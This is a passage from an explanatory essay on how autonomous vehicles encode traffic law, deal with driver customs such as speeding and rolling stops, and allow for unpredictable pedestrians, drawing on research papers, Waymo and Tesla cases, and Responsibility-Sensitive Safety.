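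The two teams used much of the same mathematics for space and time, so they disagreed mainly about the law. Two teams and two rules are too few to show how widely interpretations vary. Each team also had a product in mind, so it is hard to tell whether they read the law differently or had different engineering needs. Still, if two teams can write different versions of a rule that specifies distances, vaguer rules will probably lead to more versions.

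### Encoding a whole highway code

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, tried to cover an entire code. They analysed all 307 rules of the British Highway Code, left out those that make no sense for an AV, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and wrote 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. Each rule lists the beliefs and intentions a car must have for it to apply. A rule r applies in a situation s if

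beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s) and intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s)

and if both belong to the same context, either standard driving or an emergency. The program then returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the code only advises it.

In one example, a car has left a foggy area with its fog lights still on. The program returns four things the car must do: switch off the fog lights, show consideration for others, drive with care and attention, and not drive dangerously. Only the first is a specific action. Collenette and colleagues say that consideration is very difficult to define, and they leave it aside.

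They also ran simulated cars on a simple grid of roads. One car, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed every "must" and ignored every "should". It turned right in front of oncoming traffic and stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car. They would fail it in a driving test, although they consider its driving technically legal. Much of what "considerate" means in practice seems to be in the advisory rules, so a developer who encodes only the binding rules leaves it out.

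The program doesn't check whether the actions it returns conflict, and leaves the choice to the car. It also takes a lot of labour, because people have to write the rules, revise them when the law changes, and write new ones for each country.

### Handing the work to language models

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated part of that labour for Chinese law. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and built a catalogue of 227 features that a traffic scene can have, such as a T-junction or a work zone. A language model labels each provision with the features it presupposes, and the provision applies when the scene has all of them. This is much the same subset test that Collenette and colleagues used.

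Without trained prompts, the model found 96% of the right features, but fewer than one in five of the features it named were correct. For instance, it linked crosswalks to provisions that mention traffic lights, because the two often occur together. Jian and colleagues then trained a short prompt for each feature. With these prompts, the model still found 95% of the right features, and about three in four of its answers were correct.

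The next step was to derive what a car must and must not do in a given scene. The researchers wrote reference answers by hand for 896 combinations of features and scored the model by how many words its answers shared with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the best alternative methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. The improvement is large, but word overlap is a weak test of legal accuracy because an answer with the wrong speed limit can differ from the right one by a single word.

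Jian and colleagues also installed their monitor in competing cars at a national autonomous driving competition in China. Twenty AV systems from research institutions drove on real roads among virtual traffic, and the monitor compared their trajectories with the legal requirements. Seventeen of the 20 crossed lane markings illegally, for example by driving over double yellow lines or changing lanes across a solid white one. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

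The trial shows that software can check a moving car against requirements drawn from statutes. Its figures don't measure how often AVs break the law in ordinary traffic, because the organisers designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, and a system counts towards the figure for a type of violation even if it committed only one. The entrants were also research systems, not commercial robotaxis. Jian and colleagues leave for future work the harder question of when a car is justified in breaking such a requirement, for instance by crossing a line to avoid a crash.

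*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to that question. Its benchmark has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of five countries, with images from a driving simulator. The questions are divided into five levels. The first covers single rules, the next three cover rules that a driver can follow together, and the fifth covers rules that conflict. For example, a driver cannot obey both a minimum speed of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog.

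The best of the 14 models, GPT-5 pro, answered 87% of the single-rule questions correctly but only 44% of the conflict questions, where guessing would give 25%. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised its conflict score only to 47%, so poor vision explains little of the failure. A much smaller model reached 60% after training on the benchmark's questions. Thirty human drivers, who answered a sample from each level, scored above 98%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

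Ma and colleagues marked the conflict questions using a fixed order of priority: pedestrian safety, making way for emergency vehicles, officers' commands, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way, defensive driving and, last, emergency exceptions. They cite two Chinese legal texts for this order, although the questions cover five countries. Taken literally, it puts road markings above emergency exceptions, which few lawyers would accept in every case. Even so, the human scores suggest that most of the marked answers agree with ordinary judgement. But a low score measures disagreement with this order as well as weak reasoning. Three of the tested models, including GPT-5 pro, had also vetted the questions and accepted the marked answers as valid, so approving an answer was evidently easier for them than picking it out of four.

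Answering questions about rules is also different from driving by them. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that takes in a camera image and outputs steering and throttle. It first imitated an automated expert driver in a simulator. Then the researchers rewarded it for keeping three parts of the Highway Code, with a penalty for straying from what the expert did. To calculate the reward, they had to put numbers on the code:

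- For a safe speed, they derived separate limits from the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and required the car to stay below the lowest.
- For a safe following distance, they multiplied a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle.
- For the priority of vulnerable road users, they required the car to start slowing down in listed situations, such as when a pedestrian is crossing a road it is turning into.

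The share of checks that the model passed rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% after the rule-based training. After imitation alone, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, but the overall figure hid this because such moments made up a small part of the test. After the rule-based training, it always slowed down in these situations. Following distance hardly improved, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 (always violates) to +1 (always complies). Dagda and colleagues attribute this to how much the required gap depends on other vehicles and changing conditions.

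The scores show only that the model satisfied the researchers' version of the Highway Code. For example, a car that starts to brake for a pedestrian passes the priority check even if it brakes too gently to let them cross. The distance formula uses only the largest factor, so if rain doubles the required distance and fog adds half, a wet road in fog requires twice the base distance. Multiplying the factors would give three times the base distance, and the Highway Code doesn't specify which method is right. In these tests, the model proposed actions for about 3,600 recorded simulator images rather than driving a route, and the calculation of where those actions would lead left out tyre slip.

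### What language models have changed

Language models have made it much easier to find the provisions that apply and draft formal versions of them. They have also eased the common-sense problem. Prakken cited a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians as column-shaped blurs of pixels, and so could not have spotted a police officer waving at traffic to stop. Dagda and colleagues could ask a general-purpose model whether an image shows a wet road or a pedestrian about to cross. Such a model makes mistakes, but developers can measure and reduce them.

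*SanDRA* checks traffic rules in a separate verification step instead of putting them in the language model's prompt, because the model may interpret prompted rules ambiguously and reasons about them only implicitly. When a rule is written as a separate formula, an engineer or a regulator can at least see which interpretation the car is using.

In each of these studies, though, people decided what counted as correct. Jian and colleagues wrote reference requirements by hand, Ma and colleagues adopted an order of priority, and Dagda and colleagues chose thresholds. A language model can propose a number for "reasonable and prudent", and a better model may propose a more sensible one, but the number has no legal authority until a legislature, regulator or court adopts it.

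Some disputes would therefore remain even with more facts or computing power. In 2021, San Francisco and the robotaxi company Cruise disagreed about where its cars could lawfully stop to pick up and drop off passengers. Both sides could know exactly where a car had stopped and still disagree about whether it was allowed to stop there. People can likewise disagree about how much of a junction a yielding car must leave free, or how much consideration a driver owes to others. Courts answer such questions one case at a time, usually after something has gone wrong, whereas an AV needs an answer beforehand.

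Lawmakers can set numerical standards. United Nations vehicle regulations already specify following distances for some automated systems that still rely on a human driver. Prakken suggests that governments and industry, perhaps with insurers, agree on similar standards. The Law Commissions of the United Kingdom thought a complete digital highway code might be desirable but "extremely difficult to produce".

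Until such standards exist, a developer can apply the stricter reading wherever a rule is unclear, as the two-version approach to the German rule allows. If an AV follows at 64 metres on a motorway, its developer is unlikely to have to argue about whether 30 would have been enough. But in dense traffic other drivers will keep moving into that gap, and the AV will have to drop back each time.

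## What should a car do when drivers' customs depart from the law?

Drivers who move into an AV's 64-metre gap are following a custom. On a busy motorway, many people leave less room than official guidance recommends and treat a long gap as free space. The AV's developer can program it to copy them or to keep the longer gap. The better choice depends on how the custom relates to the law, which varies between customs.

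### Filling gaps, adding courtesies and breaking rules

Some customs settle what the law leaves open. Two cars may meet on a street with parked cars on both sides and room for only one to pass. The Highway Code's rule about giving way before an obstruction doesn't help, because both drivers face an obstruction, so if both obeyed, neither would move. Usually the driver nearer to a space between the parked cars slows down early, to show that they are giving way, and pulls into it.

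Other customs add a courtesy that the law doesn't require. A driver waiting in a side street has no right to enter a slow queue on the main road, but someone in the queue will often leave a space. This delays that person, and everyone behind, by about two seconds. Leaving a space also carries some risk, since the driver who is let out may not see a cyclist riding past the queue.

The remaining customs contradict the law. They include keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, rolling through stop signs, and making a Massachusetts left.

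On the narrow street and in the queue, some feasible trajectories are both legal and expected by other road users, so the AV can follow both law and custom as long as it knows the custom. When custom contradicts the law, no feasible trajectory satisfies both, and the developer has to decide which gives way.

Even knowing the custom is hard, because it varies from place to place. A British driver who flashes the headlights usually means "after you", although the Highway Code allows the flash only to let others know you are there. In Italy the same flash is more likely to mean "I'm coming through". According to Communications of the ACM, people in Pittsburgh who have dug their cars out of the snow sometimes leave a chair in the parking space to reserve it. An AV that learned to park in Phoenix might not recognize that the space is reserved.

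### Keeping up with traffic

In 2007, students filmed themselves driving at exactly the 55 mph speed limit on Interstate 285 around Atlanta, where people typically drove at 75 or more. According to Communications of the ACM, a huge queue built up behind the students, and some drivers used the shoulder to get past. Blocking a motorway takes several cars side by side, so a single AV in the right-hand lane would cause much less trouble, though a large fleet spread across all the lanes might cause more.

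On city streets, speeding is common but far from universal. Waymo (2023) analysed ten days of traffic in San Francisco and Phoenix and found that vehicles were speeding as much as 47% of the time, a few of them by more than 25 mph. An AV that keeps to the limit there is doing what many other drivers do.

Freeways are the harder case, because there is a plausible argument that driving more slowly than everyone else is dangerous. If the next lane carries k vehicles per mile at speed v, a car travelling at speed u passes or is passed by k × |v − u| of them every hour. With 20 vehicles per mile at 75 mph, 200 vehicles an hour overtake a car doing 65, and none overtake one doing 75. Each pass is a chance for someone to change lanes carelessly. A car doing 85 would pass 200 vehicles an hour, so by this measure driving 10 mph slower than traffic is as bad as driving 10 mph faster.

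David Solomon's 1964 study of crashes on American rural highways found, roughly, that cars near the average speed crashed least and that the crash rate rose for both slower and faster cars, a U-shaped pattern known as the Solomon curve. Road to Autonomy's newsletter *Waymo's Highway Launch* mentions the curve when it asks whether a 65 mph cap is the safest choice in traffic moving at 70–75 mph.

Later researchers found problems with the slow half of the curve. Solomon had measured the speeds of ordinary traffic, but he relied on estimates for the cars that crashed, and errors in those estimates can produce a U shape on their own. Suppose 9,000 cars drive at 60 mph, 500 at 50 and 500 at 70, and 1% of each group crashes, which makes 90, 5 and 5 crashes. If the police mistakenly record five of the 90 as driving at 50 mph and five as driving at 70, the recorded crash rate is 2% for the slow and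 fast cars and 0.9% for the rest.

The other problem is that a car slowing down to turn counts as a slow car, even though the turn may have caused the crash. *Accidents, Speed Deviation and Speed Limits* (West and Dunn, 1971) left out turning vehicles, and the curve became much flatter. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden and colleagues, 1997) compared the reconstructed speeds of crashed cars in 60 km/h zones in Adelaide with the speeds of other cars at the same places. The risk roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, while slower cars had no measurably higher risk. Those were city streets, so the study doesn't establish how risky it is to drive at 65 mph among cars doing 75.

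With a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², a car doing 65 mph stops in 82 metres. A car that started at 75 mph would still be moving at about 42 mph at that point. An AV that matches illegal speeds is therefore fairly certain to do more harm in a crash, while the benefit of matching them is disputed.

The case for speeding is stronger when it is brief and for a specific reason. *My Car Broke the Law*, a post from the Michigan Technology Law Review, describes an AV joining a crowded highway where the only safe gap requires going 1 mph over the limit. A car that can never exceed the limit might have to brake hard on the slip road, which the driver behind would not expect. But if the AV speeds and then crashes, a court would probably find the manufacturer negligent per se, meaning that breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself.

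The same post discusses a proposal to give AVs the leeway that British police chiefs suggest for human drivers, which is 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. That would allow 79 mph on a 70 mph road, which would cover the merging car. But police tolerance works partly because drivers can't be sure of it, and a fleet that planned its journeys around 79 mph would in effect make that the new limit. A narrower exception, for merging or for getting away from a hazard, avoids this.

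Waymo's stated policy is close to that. When it opened its freeway service in November 2025, its cars were to keep up with traffic only up to the speed limit, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*, citing CNBC, reported that they could exceed it "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances". FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reported that Waymo also said the policy could change as the technology developed. One of the first passengers in Los Angeles told the station that his car stayed mostly in the right-hand lanes and never went above 65 mph. He gave the ride a B-plus and wished it had gone faster.

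A year later, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its American markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The incidents the department cited had little to do with the speed-limit policy. Three robotaxis had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. The second incident does show that a posted limit is only a maximum, and that the right speed may be far below it when an officer sets the pace.

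Custom is a particularly poor excuse for speeding near schools, where one or two miles per hour can determine whether a car stops in time, as in the Santa Monica crash. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Three videos and a complaint can't show whether the cars were copying human drivers or had missed the signs.

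### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla once programmed a custom that breaks the law, and wrote down exactly when it applied. In October 2020 it gave some users of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software a feature called "rolling stop". FSD is a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, so these cars weren't AVs, but the design question is the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) sets out the conditions. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if:

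- the driver had switched the feature on;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop at below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- it had a good enough view;
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car made a full stop. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the feature in all 53,822 affected vehicles through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

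Musk had a point, because 5.6 mph is only 2.5 m/s, and a car with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds can stop from that speed in under a metre. But the benefit was tiny. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², rolling through saves 1.25 seconds, plus however long it would have stood still. The conditions also depended on the software detecting everyone near the junction. A stop sign protects people partly because it makes drivers stop even when they believe nobody is there, and an exception for junctions that look empty removes that protection when the software has missed someone. The lack of known crashes is weak evidence about that risk, since the recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops the cars made.

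Rolling stops may be a habit rather than a social norm, since at an empty junction nobody is there to expect a driver to roll through. Any expectation comes mainly from the driver behind. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a San Francisco resident who rolls through stop signs herself and doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on a quiet street. But she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when rolling is safe.

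Most of the violations in the federal investigation into later versions of FSD look like mistakes rather than local custom, since no community of drivers expects people to drive on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA opened the investigation, which covers about 2.9 million Teslas, on 7 October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, with no deaths. Most reports describe cars entering a junction on a red light or moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed it.

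NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) records that the agency had 62 complaints by December 2025 and had asked Tesla for details of every similar incident it knew of. In January, Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended part of the deadline to 23 February. Electrek reported that the investigation was still running in March 2026.

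### What hesitant cars do to other people

Other road users may find an AV hard to deal with if it obeys every law but ignores drivers' customs. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, who studies how people interact with computers, says that drivers show their intentions by slowing down or speeding up, and that this is hard for computers to interpret.

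On the narrow street, for example, a driver who brakes gently 30 metres before the parked cars is offering to wait. An AV may brake at the same place only because its forecast of the oncoming car is uncertain, then speed up again when the forecast improves. By then the other driver may have taken the braking as an offer and entered the gap, leaving the two cars facing each other in a space wide enough for one, even though neither has broken a rule.

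Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for such problems in 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos. Their study, *The Halting Problem*, won a best-paper award at a leading conference on human–computer interaction (University of Copenhagen, 2023). In The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, Brown explains that when something unusual happened, the cars most often stopped in the road. A car that stops in front of a fire engine blocks it and creates a new hazard, even though developers may regard stopping as the neutral choice. The videos also show cars stopping in ordinary situations.

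Videos like these are good evidence of how an interaction goes wrong, because researchers can replay them and see who slowed down first. But they can't reliably show how often this happens, since people upload the drives they find interesting and the cars in a 2023 study used older software.

Waymo has since given its cars a driving style it calls "confidently assertive". According to Katherine Bindley, who covered the change for the Wall Street Journal, a Waymo that reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car used to always let the other go first. She told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that a Waymo is now more likely to go if it gets there first. Waymo's managers argue that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that assertive ones are easier for others to predict. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) quotes one of them,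 David Margines, as saying that assertive cars "blend into the environment".

Passengers have noticed the change in Waymo's driving. Human Progress' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, an excerpt from a Wall Street Journal article, includes an account from a San Francisco resident who recalls sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, but now finds that they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

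Much of this assertiveness is lawful. A car that takes its turn at a four-way stop is using a right of way that the older software gave up. But people have also seen Waymos change lanes without signalling, and in San Bruno one made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers. Since July 2026, California police have been able to cite the manufacturer for such violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and hasn't tried to make them bend any. If so, the violations may be ordinary errors or a side effect of training on human driving. Either way, Margines's argument doesn't apply to them, because changing lanes without signalling makes a car harder to predict.

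Waymo also told Bindley that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That figure covers all of its driving, so it doesn't isolate the more assertive style's effect on safety.

### Should cars adapt to people, or people to cars?

One way to reduce these clashes is to make AVs drive more like people. Human drivers have spent years learning what to expect from one another, and if AVs behave differently, everyone has to remember which of two sets of expectations applies. The early crash record gives this some support. AVs had just under 20 crashes in 2015, and in most of them an ordinary car rear-ended a slow-moving AV, usually with little damage.

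The best reply is that a common behaviour isn't necessarily a good standard. Speed limits reflect a public decision about how much risk drivers may impose on other people, and a driver who speeds imposes more than that. A developer that copies this driver in effect overrules the public decision. An AV can also be predictable without breaking the law. A car that always comes to a full stop is easy to predict once people know this, and a driver who runs into the back of it was probably following too closely.

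The alternative is to make people drive more like AVs. Speed limiters would bring human drivers' speeds closer to those of law-abiding AVs, alcohol interlocks would keep drunk drivers off the road, and collision warnings would help people react sooner. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, although drivers can override it.

Some people see compulsory speed limiters as an attack on freedom, and a Canadian lorry driver challenged an order to use one in court on those grounds. Others think there is dignity in choosing to obey the law instead of having a machine enforce it. But nobody has a legal right to speed, and drivers with limiters still have to apply many other rules themselves. The case for limiters becomes stronger if AVs prove much safer than human drivers, because people who choose the more dangerous way to travel could reasonably owe others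 extra precautions. That argument doesn't apply to people who have no real choice because they can't afford an AV or live where none operate.

A more serious difficulty is that cars stay on the road for well over a decade, so even if every new car had a limiter that drivers couldn't override, AVs would share the road with older cars for years. People may also adapt in unhelpful ways, such as stepping in front of cars they know will stop. And a limiter can't settle who goes first on a narrow street, because there is no rule there to enforce.

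AVs have to learn from people how to take turns, when to leave a space and how to signal with their speed. They have much less reason to copy speeding and rolling stops, because they can usually manage without them. Where almost everyone breaks a speed limit, as on the Atlanta beltway, the limit itself may be wrong, and the authorities should then raise it or enforce it. Who may authorise an AV to exceed the limit in the meantime is a separate question.

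Even useful customs need checking, because a developer who copies how people take turns also copies any bias in whom they make wait. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had Black and white men of similar build and dress cross at the same marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. The Black men waited about a third longer than the white men, and twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. It was a small experiment in one city, but a planner that learned to yield from those drivers could learn the same bias.

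How likely a car is to learn drivers' racial bias in yielding depends on its design. A planner that receives only a position, a speed and the label "pedestrian" can't respond to skin colour, though it could still learn to yield less in neighbourhoods where drivers yield less. An end-to-end system that works from camera images could learn the bias in more ways. Developers can test for this by changing only a simulated pedestrian's appearance, but they will find only the biases they think to check.

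Customs among drivers can also suit drivers while making things harder for other people. A driver who rolls through a stop sign saves a second or two, but a pedestrian about to cross has to work out whether the car will stop. Pedestrians never agreed to this, and data collected from cars mostly records the drivers' view. A bad habit also spreads differently in a fleet. One person's rolling stop affects the junctions on that person's route, whereas Tesla sent its rolling-stop feature to users' cars in one software update and removed it in another.

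## How far should a car allow for people who behave unexpectedly?

An AV that follows the law and local customs will still meet people who follow neither. Someone standing at the kerb will probably stay there, but may step out. The developer has to decide which possible actions the car must be ready for.

At one extreme, a car could allow for every movement a person might make. Someone who walks at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 4.5 metres of where they are now in three seconds. If the planner avoids everywhere that people could reach, two people on opposite kerbs block a seven-metre street. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. But a feasible path typically exists, as Trautman (2013) points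 out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

The other extreme is to plan only for what each person is most likely to do. If 999 in every 1,000 people at the kerb stay there, the car drives past all 1,000 at full speed, including the one who steps out, because each of them was most likely to stay. A large fleet may pass 1,000 people many times a day.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a middle course called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who work at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, and could avoid that risk only by staying parked. They therefore aim only for an AV that never causes a collision and can compensate for other people's reasonable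 mistakes.

They present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. It has five rules:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way, because it is for others to give.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any collision that you can avoid without causing another.

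Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules they could prove safe, because test driving can't show that a risk is very low. They calculate that showing an AV causes a death less than once in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count would start again after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that distance.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

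d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car (here the AV) and the front car.
- ρ is the AV's response time.
- a is the hardest the AV might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the AV commits to once it responds.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the AV allows for in the front car.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula resembles the German following rule's, but it allows for the AV speeding up when the car ahead brakes. It also assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, which rules out the mid-braking collision that the simpler formula could miss.

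Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The AV responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and commits to braking at 4 m/s², while the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The AV then needs

d_min = 15 + 0.25 + 31²/8 − 30²/16 = 79 metres

If it commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead, the distance falls to 39 metres.

When the gap drops below d_min, the AV may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. This works because the gap has to shrink to d_min before the AV can hit the car ahead, and d_min is defined to leave enough room for that response.

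The AV makes the same calculation for every vehicle around it and follows the strictest result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these results can't contradict one another. If they had also required a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, the car might have had to accelerate for one driver and brake for another at the same time.

Similar reasoning lets the car drive down the street with a person on each kerb. If a standing pedestrian takes half a second to respond, and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², the car has to allow for 50 centimetres of movement instead of 4.5 metres. The difference comes from assuming that someone who starts walking towards danger will notice it and stop. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, RSS lets the car assume that they will stay on the pavement. If they step out while the car has room to stop, it must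 brake, but RSS doesn't hold it responsible if they step out too late for that.

### Why a 79-metre gap fills up

At 30 m/s, 79 metres is a gap of 2.6 seconds, longer than the two seconds the Highway Code recommends. A five-metre car that moves into the middle of it has 37 metres, or 1.2 seconds, both in front and behind. A driver used to one-second gaps would consider that an ordinary space to move into.

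The AV now has a gap of 37 metres but needs 79. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the traffic, it takes 21 seconds to recover the missing 42 metres, and another driver may move in during that time. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too close is responsible for the danger, but the AV still has to restore the gap if it can do so safely. This safety rule conflicts with the social norm of treating a long gap as free space.

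With a gap of 39 metres, a driver who moved in would have only 17 metres in front and 17 metres behind, so fewer drivers would try. But the shorter gap requires the AV to commit to harder braking, at 6 m/s². If rain limits braking to 5 m/s², the AV has to recalculate the gap.

The shorter gap also leaves less margin if the front car stops faster than the formula allows for. Suppose it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. An AV that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 71 metres to stop. From 79 metres back it stops in time, but from 39 metres back it hits the front car at about 23 m/s (82 km/h).

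An AV that committed to braking at only 4 m/s² and still had to be sure of stopping would need 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off between caution and usefulness. If b_max is infinite, the AV has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. They think regulators should set these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about other people.

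### What is reasonably foreseeable?

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering professional body IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer has to consider when building a safety model, whether RSS or a competitor. It covers a set of driving scenarios and includes only behaviour that experience suggests is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts this approach with having a car consider that people could jump sideways into the road at a moment's notice.

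The developer still needs numbers. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives methods for choosing values to suit the context, updating them as a scene unfolds, and checking them against the safety model's output. For example, a developer might assume that a child outside a school could run into the road, but that an adult waiting at a crossing would stay put. The IEEE working group warns that following the practice doesn't guarantee the whole system is safe. The two documents provide a common list of behaviours, so a regulator can ask two companies what each assumes about the same one.

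### Objections to RSS

The proof concerns planning, so it assumes that the car has detected everyone and measured their speeds correctly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later work that extends it to uncertain perception and safe swerves, and an attempt to calibrate the following distance using recordings of ordinary driving.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye stated its RSS rules in equations of motion rather than formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. The paper offers a logic of obligations and permissions instead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used proof-checking software to confirm that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, with a method that also carries the proof over to working code. But following another car is the simplest part of the model, and junctions and pedestrians involve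 many more definitions.

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) explains that the Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, regardless of the code's other provisions. A court might therefore blame a car that hits someone who steps out against a red light, even when the car is not at fault under RSS, if a careful driver would have seen that the pedestrian was drunk or very young and slowed down. RSS can allow for this by using different assumptions for different people, but then much of the safety depends on how well the car tells them apart.

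D'Amato and colleagues also object that RSS doesn't specifically consider cases where obeying the traffic code conflicts with avoiding harm. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page partly answers this objection. If an object suddenly appears in the AV's path, the car must veer into the next lane, even if that breaks a rule about lane lines, provided it doesn't cause a different collision. This doesn't help the AV stuck behind a delivery van, because the AV has no collision to avoid.

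### The crossing as a game of chicken

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that an AV that tried never to affect anyone else, changing lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust, would be over-cautious and block traffic. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts of where everyone else is heading, unless its planner models cooperation. For example, five people walking abreast down a corridor leave no gap, but they will usually make one for somebody coming the other way.

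What people do therefore depends partly on what the car does. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses this at pedestrian crossings with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose that giving way costs either side five seconds:

| | Car keeps going | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Collision | Pedestrian loses nothing, car loses 5 s |
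| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 5 s, car loses nothing | Both lose 5 s and still have to settle who goes first |

The two outcomes in which exactly one side gives way are stable. Each is a Nash equilibrium, which *Driving is a Game* (2025) defines as a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. When both sides give way, they can end up in a stand-off like the one on the narrow street, a problem *Walking with Robots* (2026) also describes.

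Which stable outcome occurs depends on what each side expects. Let q be the probability that the car keeps going, and C the cost of a collision to the pedestrian, measured in seconds. Crossing costs qC on average and waiting costs 5, so the pedestrian gains by crossing if

q < 5/C

If being hit is as bad as losing ten million seconds, or about four months, q has to be below one in two million for crossing to be the better choice. Pedestrians can't trust an unknown human driver that much. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball writes that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because the driver may be inattentive or drunk. If a car is certain to yield, q is zero and crossing is always the better choice, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has enough room to brake.

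This could keep an AV from moving even if its forecasts are perfect. A seven-metre street takes about five seconds to cross on foot, so a dozen people a minute, evenly spaced, could hold up a car for as long as they kept coming. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of his work, Millard-Ball expects AVs to be slower in cities, which may put off buyers, but he also sees a possible benefit in a shift towards neighbourhoods designed around walking.

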